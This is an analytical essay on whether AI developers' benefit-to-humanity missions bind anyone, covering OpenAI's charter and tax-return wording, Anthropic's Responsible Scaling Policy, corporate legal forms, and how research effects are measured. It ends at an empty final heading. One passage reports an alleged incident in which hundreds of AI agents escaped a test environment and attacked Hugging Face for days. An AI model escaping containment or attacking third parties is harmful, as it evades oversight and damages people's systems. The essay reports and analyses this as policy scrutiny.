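# Can AI Research Be Steered Toward Benefiting People? Stated Intentions and Enforceable Commitments

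## What turns a good intention into a commitment?

An AI research programme is a sustained effort to make AI systems more capable, safer or better understood. Whoever runs one decides which questions to fund, which models to train, what to test before release and what to publish. Universities and governments run such programmes too, but training the most capable general-purpose models takes so much computing power that a small group of companies does most of it. These frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their research and business are hard to separate because the models they train are also their products.

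Several of these companies declare a purpose beyond profit. OpenAI's charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

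Outsiders have a practical reason to care whether such words bind anyone, because they live with the consequences of the research and have no vote on it. Research can cause harm even before it leads to a product. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its internal testing. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. If these unproven allegations are right, the assurance did not protect the people who relied on it.

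Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society, according to experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

### From stated intention to enforceable commitment

A stated intention publicly declares a purpose but names no specific act, so nobody can clearly breach it. A commitment sets out what an organisation will or will not do under given conditions, specifically enough for an observer to recognise a breach. The commitment becomes enforceable when someone other than the organisation can force it to comply or penalise it for a breach.

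OpenAI's charter contains both a stated intention and a commitment. It says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In law, a fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty to particular beneficiaries, who can usually go to court over it. Humanity cannot, so this is a stated intention despite the legal vocabulary. OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is a commitment because it specifies an act and a condition, but OpenAI keeps some discretion, since it judges whether a rival is value-aligned and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

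A promise's label is a poor guide to whether anyone can enforce it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls building AI "in service of humanity" the company's "first commitment", but names no act that would break it. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 investor prospectus, but the words were never legally binding, according to ABC News.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to conditions with California's attorney general in return for the state not opposing its restructuring. One condition was that, within a year, one more director would sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on that of its for-profit company. The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that OpenAI has betrayed the intent of the agreement, but this condition was worded specifically enough that even the report card acknowledges it was met when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was appointed in September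 2026.

Many promises fail because the people who want to enforce them lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Even a citizen with excellent evidence that a developer has abandoned its mission will usually have no standing. A company may also break an enforceable promise if the enforcer lacks the evidence, money or will to act, and it may honour an unenforceable one for years.

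### Six questions to put to a promise

1. What act would count as a breach?
2. Who could see it?
3. Who could act on it?
4. What is the penalty?
5. Who may change the text?
6. What does keeping it cost?

A statement is only an intention if nobody can describe what would breach it, and at most an unenforceable commitment if nobody outside the organization that made it can act on a breach. The other answers help show how well a promise is likely to hold up. An organization that may edit its promise can avoid a breach by changing the text first, and a company that keeps an easy promise has given little evidence that it would keep a difficult one.

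Take the mission that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It is hard to name an act that would breach it. The phrase could mean that every person ends up better off, or only that total gains exceed total losses, and the charter contains no measure, baseline or date. Failing to build AGI would not count either, since OpenAI will "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others get there. With no describable breach, an observer has nothing to look for and no penalty can follow. (The mission does have a second life as the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose assets the attorney general supervises, but a dispute there would turn on what the nonprofit did with those assets.)

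OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Simon Willison, a programmer who compared the mission statements in the company's successive tax filings, found that OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022 and dropped it in the filing for 2024. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion but described "safely" as present in every earlier filing, which conflicts with Willison's comparison. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the for-profit company's mission, but this requirement does not give the state a veto. Keeping to the mission also requires OpenAI to give up almost nothing, because its leaders could describe nearly any course of action as serving it.

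A promise to pause training is different. The example comes from a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish one, according to CalMatters' summary of the law. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, before that law existed. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks designed to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided.

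Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Staff would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If a test crossed the warning threshold while the required security was missing, training had to stop, so continuing would be a recognisable breach. After pausing, however, staff could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and resume.

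Outsiders would have had trouble catching a violation. Anthropic assigned a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to report any deficiencies each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The public would get test results after a model's release, "where possible". The policy gave outsiders no right to act on a violation and named no penalty for one. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent, and it had to publish any change before acting on it. Anthropic also foresaw "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. By April 2026 the policy had reached version 3.1, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

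Keeping the promise to pause could be very expensive, since competitors would keep training. Anthropic evidently expected this and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. During the pause, customers would keep the models they already had.

OpenAI's duty to keep its headquarters in California is weaker in the signed text than in the announcement. The attorney general announced a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the duty subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law, so directors could defend a move by arguing that the mission required it. The duty to give 21 days' notice of a move has no such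 exception, so leaving without notice would be the clearest breach.

The headquarters duty does well on most of the other questions. Anyone could see if OpenAI moved its headquarters. The attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose authority both sides accepted in advance, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement sets no penalty, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. The duty is also probably easy for OpenAI to keep, because its founders started it in California and, according to the agreement, it has thousands of jobs there.

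The promise that an outsider can most easily enforce is about where OpenAI has its office. Keeping it may secure jobs and tax revenue for Californians, but OpenAI could do so and still build systems that harm everyone else. More important promises may also be enforceable. Anthropic's pause promise was about safety and was still fairly specific, but nobody outside the company had both the information and the right to act.

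### Four legal forms

Who has that right depends a good deal on how a developer is organised. A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits. The law dedicates its assets to a charitable purpose, which a state attorney general normally enforces because the public meant to benefit generally lacks standing to sue. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which still controls the for-profit company through a special class of stock. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General's Office, only this stock carries the power to appoint the company's directors.

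A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware, whose law governs both, has allowed the form since 2013, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the named benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. A decision meets this loose duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its progress to shareholders every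 two years but need not show the report to anyone else. Court rulings on PBCs are scarce, but in a 2026 case the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors selling a PBC need not pursue the highest price at the expense of its public benefit, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

In a trust, trustees hold property, such as a share with unusual voting rights, for a stated purpose or for other people's benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that the trustees' special stock generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no vote on most other shareholder matters. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters once the company's shares are on the market. The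 trustees therefore influence research only through the directors they choose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check on what terms shareholders might dissolve it. Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told students that it "has never been stress-tested".

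Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They can pursue social aims that they think are good for the business, but they have less freedom to do so when someone offers to buy the company. For example, Gadinis told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Alphabet and Microsoft are ordinary companies in this sense, as is Musk's xAI, which according to Gadinis gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation after about a year.

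### Sincere, effective, good

Arguments about whether AI companies mean to help people often conflate three claims: that the intention is sincere, that it changes decisions, and that the results are good. Sincerity is probably the least informative of these. Kreps, who is wary of relying on such companies' promises, told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Even if that is true, we still don't know what they will do when a rival is about to overtake them.

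To show that an intention changes decisions, one needs to know what the company would have done without it. This is difficult because a developer that promised to pause and one that promised nothing may behave identically if no model ever crosses the threshold for a pause. Money set aside for a pause would be better evidence, since a company that never expected to stop would have little reason to reserve it. A commitment can affect decisions even if the company is not sincere. For example, the headquarters agreement can affect where OpenAI's directors sign a lease even if they do not care about California.

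A commitment that changes a developer's decisions may still not produce good results. The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians of the company's mission could override its investors. They argue that the guardians harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A promise to pause training could also backfire. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the promise has changed a decision, but the public may be worse off.

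## What do organisations mean by AI that benefits people?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their purposes in nearly the same words. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes DeepMind's mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document under Delaware law. Both the certificate and Anthropic's filing for investors state that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

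It is hard to say whether an AI system benefits humanity when it helps some people and hurts others, as most useful technologies do. The answer depends on who counts, what the alternative was, whether gains to some can make up for losses to others, how long one waits before judging, and who judges.

### What the texts promise, and to whom

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter signed by more than 11,000 people. The signatories include three co-founders of DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. They observed that the field had mostly developed techniques that could serve any purpose, and they wanted researchers to work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable. They briefly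 explained "robust and beneficial" as meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which leaves open whether "we" is society, a system's users or the company that sells it.

Two years later, people at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the intended beneficiaries vary by principle. AI should benefit "as many people as possible", but the prosperity it creates should benefit "all of humanity". A technology that helps seven billion people and harms one billion might meet the first standard, if no alternative would help more people, but it would fail the second. Under the last principle, developers should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

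In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said AGI should benefit "all of humanity". It also said it would use any influence it had over AGI to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It is unclear whether harm to one group, such as translators, would count as harm to humanity.

Google came closest to setting a test for benefit. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles under which the company would proceed where it believed that "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". (The same document contained a pledge about weapons that Google later withdrew.) This wording at least requires Google's staff to weigh harms against benefits, although the same staff judge whether the benefits are large enough.

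AI for Good, a programme of the UN's agency for digital technology, looks for uses of AI that advance an existing set of aims, the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that member states adopted in 2015. Many of the goals include numerical targets, such as reducing maternal deaths to below 70 per 100,000 live births by 2030.

The newest of these texts is *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission and lists five principles for pursuing it: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", though elsewhere in the essay he writes more modestly that "most people" could live more meaningful lives than most can today.

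| Text | Who should benefit | Compared with what | Can gains to some offset harm to others? | Over what period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 letter | Society | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles | As many people as possible; all of humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Decades and centuries | Not stated |
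| OpenAI, 2018 charter | All of humanity | Not stated | Not stated, but no uses that harm humanity | No date | OpenAI |
| Altman, 2026 principles | Everyone | Life today, loosely | Not stated, but one principle may give way to another | No date | Democratic processes as well as AI labs |
| Anthropic's certificate | Humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Long term | Anthropic's directors, under Delaware law |
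| Google DeepMind's mission | Humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google's 2018 principles | Society | Not stated | Yes, if the benefits are substantially greater | Not stated | Google |
| The UN's AI for Good | People in every country | Numerical targets, for many goals | No rule for trading one goal against another | Mostly to 2030 | UN member states, which set the goals |

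The most important omission in these statements is probably what the benefit is compared with. Suppose a company's model enables $1 billion of fraud a year, and a careless rival's model would have enabled $3 billion if it had taken the same customers. The company has cost the public $1 billion compared with a world without either model, but saved it $2 billion compared with a world in which the rival won. A developer that always measures itself against a worse developer can call almost anything a benefit. OpenAI's charter leans towards this kind of comparison. It says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effects, because advocacy alone would not be enough. That argument is persuasive only if someone else would otherwise build AGI, and build it worse.

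Anthropic's phrase "long-term" makes it easier to justify harm now, because ten years of lost wages may look small beside a century of better medicine. It also delays judgement of a decision until the people who made it have retired or died. The UN's 2030 date has the opposite weakness, because it favours projects that produce results quickly.

Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by labs alone. But he doesn't name a vote, a public body or any procedure that would let an outsider overrule OpenAI. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who signed the 2015 letter, raised the same worry about the Asilomar principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he argues that without more transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the principles' ambiguities reasonably.

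### Giving people what they want

None of these missions includes a definition of "benefit". Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts, on which a person's life goes better when it feels better, when they get what they want, or when they have things such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not they want them. The Sustainable Development Goals resemble the third account. A government that teaches more people to read has made progress on the education goal, even if some pupils would have preferred not to go to school.

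Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another signatory of the 2015 letter, defines a machine as beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he contrasts this with the usual way of building AI, in which designers give the machine a fixed objective and hope they have chosen it well. The machine he proposes would aim only to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences were and learn about them from what people do. By preferences he means everything a person cares about, including what happens after their death.

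A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to accept human control, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value of the machine's plan to the person it serves. The machine can carry out the plan, which is worth E[U] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide. If the person knows what they want, they will allow the plan only if U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, which is never less than either alternative. For example, if the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 5.

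This works less well when people don't know what would benefit them. A patient with a cold may demand an antibiotic, which does nothing against a virus. The patient really wants to recover, so developers could tell the machine to satisfy the preferences the patient would have if better informed. But someone then has to decide what a better-informed patient would want, and a company could use that discretion to overrule its customers. People also adjust their wishes to their circumstances. A worker who has never had a safe workplace may not think to ask for one, and a machine that learned from this worker's behaviour would treat safety as unimportant.

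People's preferences also conflict. In the calculation above, U belongs to one person, but a system used by a billion people has no single U. Russell discusses this at length, starting from the utilitarian tradition of adding up everyone's preferences. Adding them up requires a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and there is no agreed method for this. It also lets large gains to some people outweigh losses to others, which the words "all of humanity" seemed to rule out. Russell's definition is an improvement for a machine with one user, but it leaves most of the hard questions open for a research programme that affects everyone.

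### One model, three verdicts

The differences are easier to see in a case. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Claude has designed protein binders from scratch. These are small proteins that attach to a target in the body, and designing them is an early step in making a drug that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Now imagine a later model that speeds up the whole of drug discovery. Over twenty years its treatments are worth $50 billion to patients. The same model, sold for office and laboratory work, displaces 100,000 workers, who lose $10 billion between them, or $100,000 each. (These figures are invented.)

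Under Google's 2018 test, the company should go ahead. The benefits are five times the losses, which is surely "substantially" more, and the test doesn't require anyone to pay the workers. Economists call a similar standard the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay them.

The answer under OpenAI's mission is different if "benefits all of humanity" means that each person ends up better off. By that standard, the model fails until someone compensates the workers for their losses. The patients and the developer have enough money between them to do this, but a developer cannot tax patients. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) therefore proposes working with policymakers on a plan that considers public wealth funds and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change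 jobs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that AI could bring instability for many workers. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem. It has also announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and might one day pay money directly to particular groups of people.

Hibbard points out that subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs, alongside enormous wealth for others, could satisfy the Asilomar principles on sharing. Such a payment is a benefit compared with having no income, but a large loss compared with the worker's old wage. Whether the model "benefits" these workers therefore depends on the baseline, which the principles don't specify.

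Applying Russell's definition requires knowing what everyone involved wants. Some of the workers would happily take $100,000 and leave. Others valued the work itself and would feel worse off even if their wages were fully replaced. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that more wealth may not be enough, since Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. But the patients want to live, presumably more strongly than most people want to keep a particular job, so the model might be beneficial on balance even if the workers got nothing. Compensating the workers with money could make the model meet OpenAI's mission, read literally, when it otherwise would not, and still leave some of them worse off in their own view.

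OpenAI could avoid these disagreements by reading "all of humanity" as humanity in total, which would bring its verdict close to Google's.

### How OpenAI's mission statement changed

OpenAI has stated its purpose in several kinds of document, including its charter, and commentators often mix them up. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, its legal founding document, give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which campaigners asked two attorneys general to protect that purpose. Charities also describe their mission briefly on Form 990, their annual tax return, but changing that description does not amend the articles. Lévesque describes the wording of the charter and of OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption as identical, but the application's statement of purpose refers to advancing "digital intelligence"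 and does not mention AGI.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns changed the most. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces six wordings from the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

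OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness from its tax return for 2018. By 2021 it had also dropped "as a whole" and changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. It added "safely" in the return for 2022, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still described a mission to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

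OpenAI's return for 2024, filed in late 2025, cut the statement to one aim, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Most of the coverage was about the removal of "safely", but the same edit removed the goal of deploying "safe AI technology", the freedom from financial pressure and the wish to spread the benefits "evenly". "Evenly" arguably did more to define benefit than "safely" did. It set a stricter standard than the charter's "broadly distributed benefits", and the 100,000 displaced workers could have cited it.

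Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion while reading the form. He concludes in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of product safety. The form is fairly weak evidence for that. The new wording has been in OpenAI's charter since 2018, so the edit may only have brought the tax return into line with the company's other texts. His point about accountability is stronger. Neither the nonprofit nor the company now has a mission that mentions safety, and he expects this to make it hard to hold their boards responsible for it. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and it gives them no explicit guidance on safety.

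OpenAI says it changed the wording of its mission but not the goal. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it says it rephrased the mission when it took on investors in 2019, and planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and "share the benefits with the world". On this account, safety is a means to the mission, so the mission statement doesn't need to mention it separately. This position is coherent, but the passage concerns a change in 2019, although Gioino presents it as OpenAI's answer about the tax form. It doesn't explain why the tax returns kept the older kind of wording for several more years, or why OpenAI added "safely" and later removed it.

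The charter has gained some legal weight. The restructuring agreements require the for-profit company to adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The charter's section on long-term safety therefore still applies to the company, regardless of what the nonprofit writes on its tax return.

### Does a mission need to define "good"?

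Critics object that any project can qualify under a mission to do good if "good" is left undefined. Altman's essay is open to this objection. He writes that OpenAI is buying "huge amounts of compute" while its revenue is relatively small, and pushing to build data centres around the world, because it believes in universal prosperity. That may well be true, but a company that wanted only to dominate its market would buy the same computers and could also call the result prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes this criticism in its headline.

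Before the restructuring, two lawyers, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), asked OpenAI in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* to spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. They wanted these definitions in the new company's certificate of incorporation, which would make them public and durable. Both had signed the campaigners' open letter, so they were not neutral, but their proposal doesn't depend on their view of the restructuring.

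Anthropic has gone some way towards a definition on its public benefit page, which reports the company's progress under five "pillars". One is that people solve the technical problems of AI safety, and another is that AI's benefits reach everyone. A third includes the aim that "democracies hold the lead in AI". This aim is much more definite than "the long-term benefit of humanity", but also more contentious, since someone in China could reasonably doubt that an American lead benefits them. Companies may prefer to stay vague because once they say what they mean by benefit, some of the people they intend to benefit can disagree.

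The best defence of a broad purpose is that nobody can foresee what AI will require. Altman's example is GPT-2, a language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now considers the worry misplaced, but credits the episode with teaching OpenAI to release models in stages and learn from each one. The removed sentence about openness is perhaps a better example. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. A permanent commitment in 2016 to share its capabilities openly would have seemed generous, but by now it might have required OpenAI to publish methods for breaking into computer systems, which could have done serious harm.

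This is a good argument against writing detailed rules into a mission, but it doesn't justify changing the rules without giving reasons. Secrecy also protects a company from competitors, so an outsider can't tell from the mission alone which motive led OpenAI to publish less. A developer can keep a broad purpose and still state, for each large decision, who it expects to gain and lose, compared with what alternative, and when it will check the results.

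Altman has promised part of this. He writes that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which is specific enough that a silent change would break it. An early test is the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it. Altman's principles do not repeat that promise, and mention only that OpenAI may at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the charter's promise stands. If that promise no longer stands, Altman's transparency commitment obliges OpenAI to say so and explain why.

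## Can anyone measure whether a research programme helps or harms people?

Even if a developer said whom it expected to benefit, compared with what, and by when, someone would still have to check. Researchers can measure individual results, such as whether a diagnostic tool catches more cancers or whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they have no accepted method for combining those results into an overall judgment of a research programme.

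### What would have happened anyway?

The effect of a programme is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it.

If a company's model designed a drug that saved 10,000 lives a year, and a rival would have found an equally good drug two years later, the company would have saved about 20,000 lives, however long doctors went on prescribing the drug. If the rival was only a month behind, the figure would be about 800. The estimate for the same drug therefore changes by a factor of 24, depending on a guess about how far behind the rival was.

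The same reasoning reduces the harm attributed to a company, so the company will be tempted to assume its rivals are slow when it counts its benefits and fast when it counts its harms. An evaluator should insist on the same assumption for both. The company may also have sped up its real rivals by publishing its methods or frightening them into spending more, and a record of its own products would not show this.

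For a single product, a randomised trial can estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers give a tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics and compare their patients with those of the other half. A research programme has no such control group, because its results spread through publications, departing staff and competition, including to clinics without the tool. A trial can therefore show that a tool is better than ordinary care, but not that the world is better off because a company trained the model behind it.

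### Tracing effects back to research

Much research serves good and bad purposes equally well. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, can help a car avoid a pedestrian or help police follow a protester. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examined how this research leads to surveillance, which had been hard to assess. According to Nature Asia (2025), the version published in Nature covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, which focused mostly on detecting humans. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, reports a fivefold increase in the number of computer vision papers linked to later surveillance patents.

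This is unusually concrete evidence about where research ends up, but a patent shows only that someone saw a use and wanted to own it. Computer vision grew enormously over the four decades the documents span, so a larger count doesn't prove that a larger share of the field serves surveillance. A system that finds lost children also counts the same as one that tracks dissidents.

Harms can take years to appear. Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, warned that discovering them may require longer studies, for which few established methods exist. An early verdict can also be too harsh, because benefits can take longer to appear than harms. A new drug may need ten years to reach patients, while a company can lay off its translators in the month a product launches.

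Many people contribute to the eventual result of a research programme. Say that a product worth 100 to the public needs both a university's algorithm and a company's computers. Each can claim the full 100, because the product wouldn't exist without it, and together they claim 200. If two laboratories instead discover the same method independently, and it is also worth 100, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Economists divide such credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each party 50 in both cases. That may be a fair way to share praise or blame, but it would mislead a funder who wants to know how much the public would lose if one project were cancelled, which is 100 in the first case and nothing in the second.

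A correct total can hide harm to some of the people it covers. Vinuesa and colleagues give the example of complex AI-enhanced farm equipment, which may not be accessible to small farmers. A country's harvest could grow while its smallest farmers lose their living. An evaluator has to visit those farmers to find this out, but researchers often don't say where to look. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on the use of "agentic" AI (systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal) for social good. Of these, 82 named no place in their titles or abstracts.

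### A small chance of a very large harm

Some programmes will probably help people but might cause a disaster. Take one with a 90% chance of a benefit worth 100, in whatever unit one likes, and a probability p of a harm worth 10,000. Its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is:

0.9 × 100 − p × 10,000 = 90 − 10,000p

If p is 0.1%, the total is +80. If p is 2%, it is −110. The sign changes at 0.9%.

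Two honest assessors who agree about the benefit and the size of the harm could easily end up on opposite sides of that line. If one puts the probability of the harm, which has never happened, at 0.5% and the other puts it at 1.5%, the first gets +40 and the second gets −60.

Experience does little to settle the matter. Being 95% confident that the probability of disaster is below 0.9% would require about 330 independent runs of the programme without a disaster, and there is only one run. A safe outcome is also almost as likely if the probability of disaster is 2% as if it is 0.1%. Someone who starts out undecided between those two figures and then sees the programme finish safely should raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to only about 50.5%.

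The result also depends on what rivals would have done without the programme. If they would have delivered four-fifths of the benefit anyway, the programme's own expected benefit falls from 90 to 18, and its net expected value turns negative once p exceeds 0.18%. If they would have created most of the danger anyway, p should include only the risk that the programme adds.

Any probability given to the rare harm is a guess, but leaving the harm out amounts to guessing zero, which is probably worse. Distrust of sums like this is still reasonable, because a critic can win any argument by naming a larger harm. If the harm is worth 1,000,000, the result changes sign at a probability of 0.009%, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a risk is above or below that.

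Existing safety tests provide little of the information needed to work out whether a research programme helps or harms people overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Of these, 79% give a pass or failure rate as their main or only result, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms.

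Yu and colleagues suggest at least multiplying how often a model fails on a type of request by how often users make that request. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, but users make the hateful requests nearly three times as often. About seven in every 100,000 queries would be hateful requests that the model answers, compared with one in 100,000 for self-harm. (Two of the four frequencies in their table don't follow from their formula, but these two do.) This measure is better than a refusal rate alone, but it still leaves out how much damage an answer does.

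### What researchers say they value

One can study what researchers say they are trying to achieve instead of measuring effects. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each one presented as desirable.

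Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data) in 89% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 4% did so rigorously. One paper discussed possible negative effects and another mentioned that there might be some. To check their consistency, pairs of researchers labelled 40% of the papers twice. Their agreement was 0.60 on links to society and 0.79 on negative effects, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

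The finding that these papers rarely discussed society is therefore fairly solid. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the dominant values, as researchers apply them, help to concentrate power. This claim depends much more on interpretation, though they also found that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade. Neither result measures how the research affected people, since a paper about a faster training method may make cancer screening cheaper without ever mentioning society.

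The newest of these papers dates from 2019, before ChatGPT and before conferences began asking authors for impact statements. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Mentions of seven of the ten became more common in the AI-related fields. Researchers' priorities may have changed, or they may have learned to write what reviewers like to read. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling but rejected it because it missed subtle statements and favoured values that are easy to spot.

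### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

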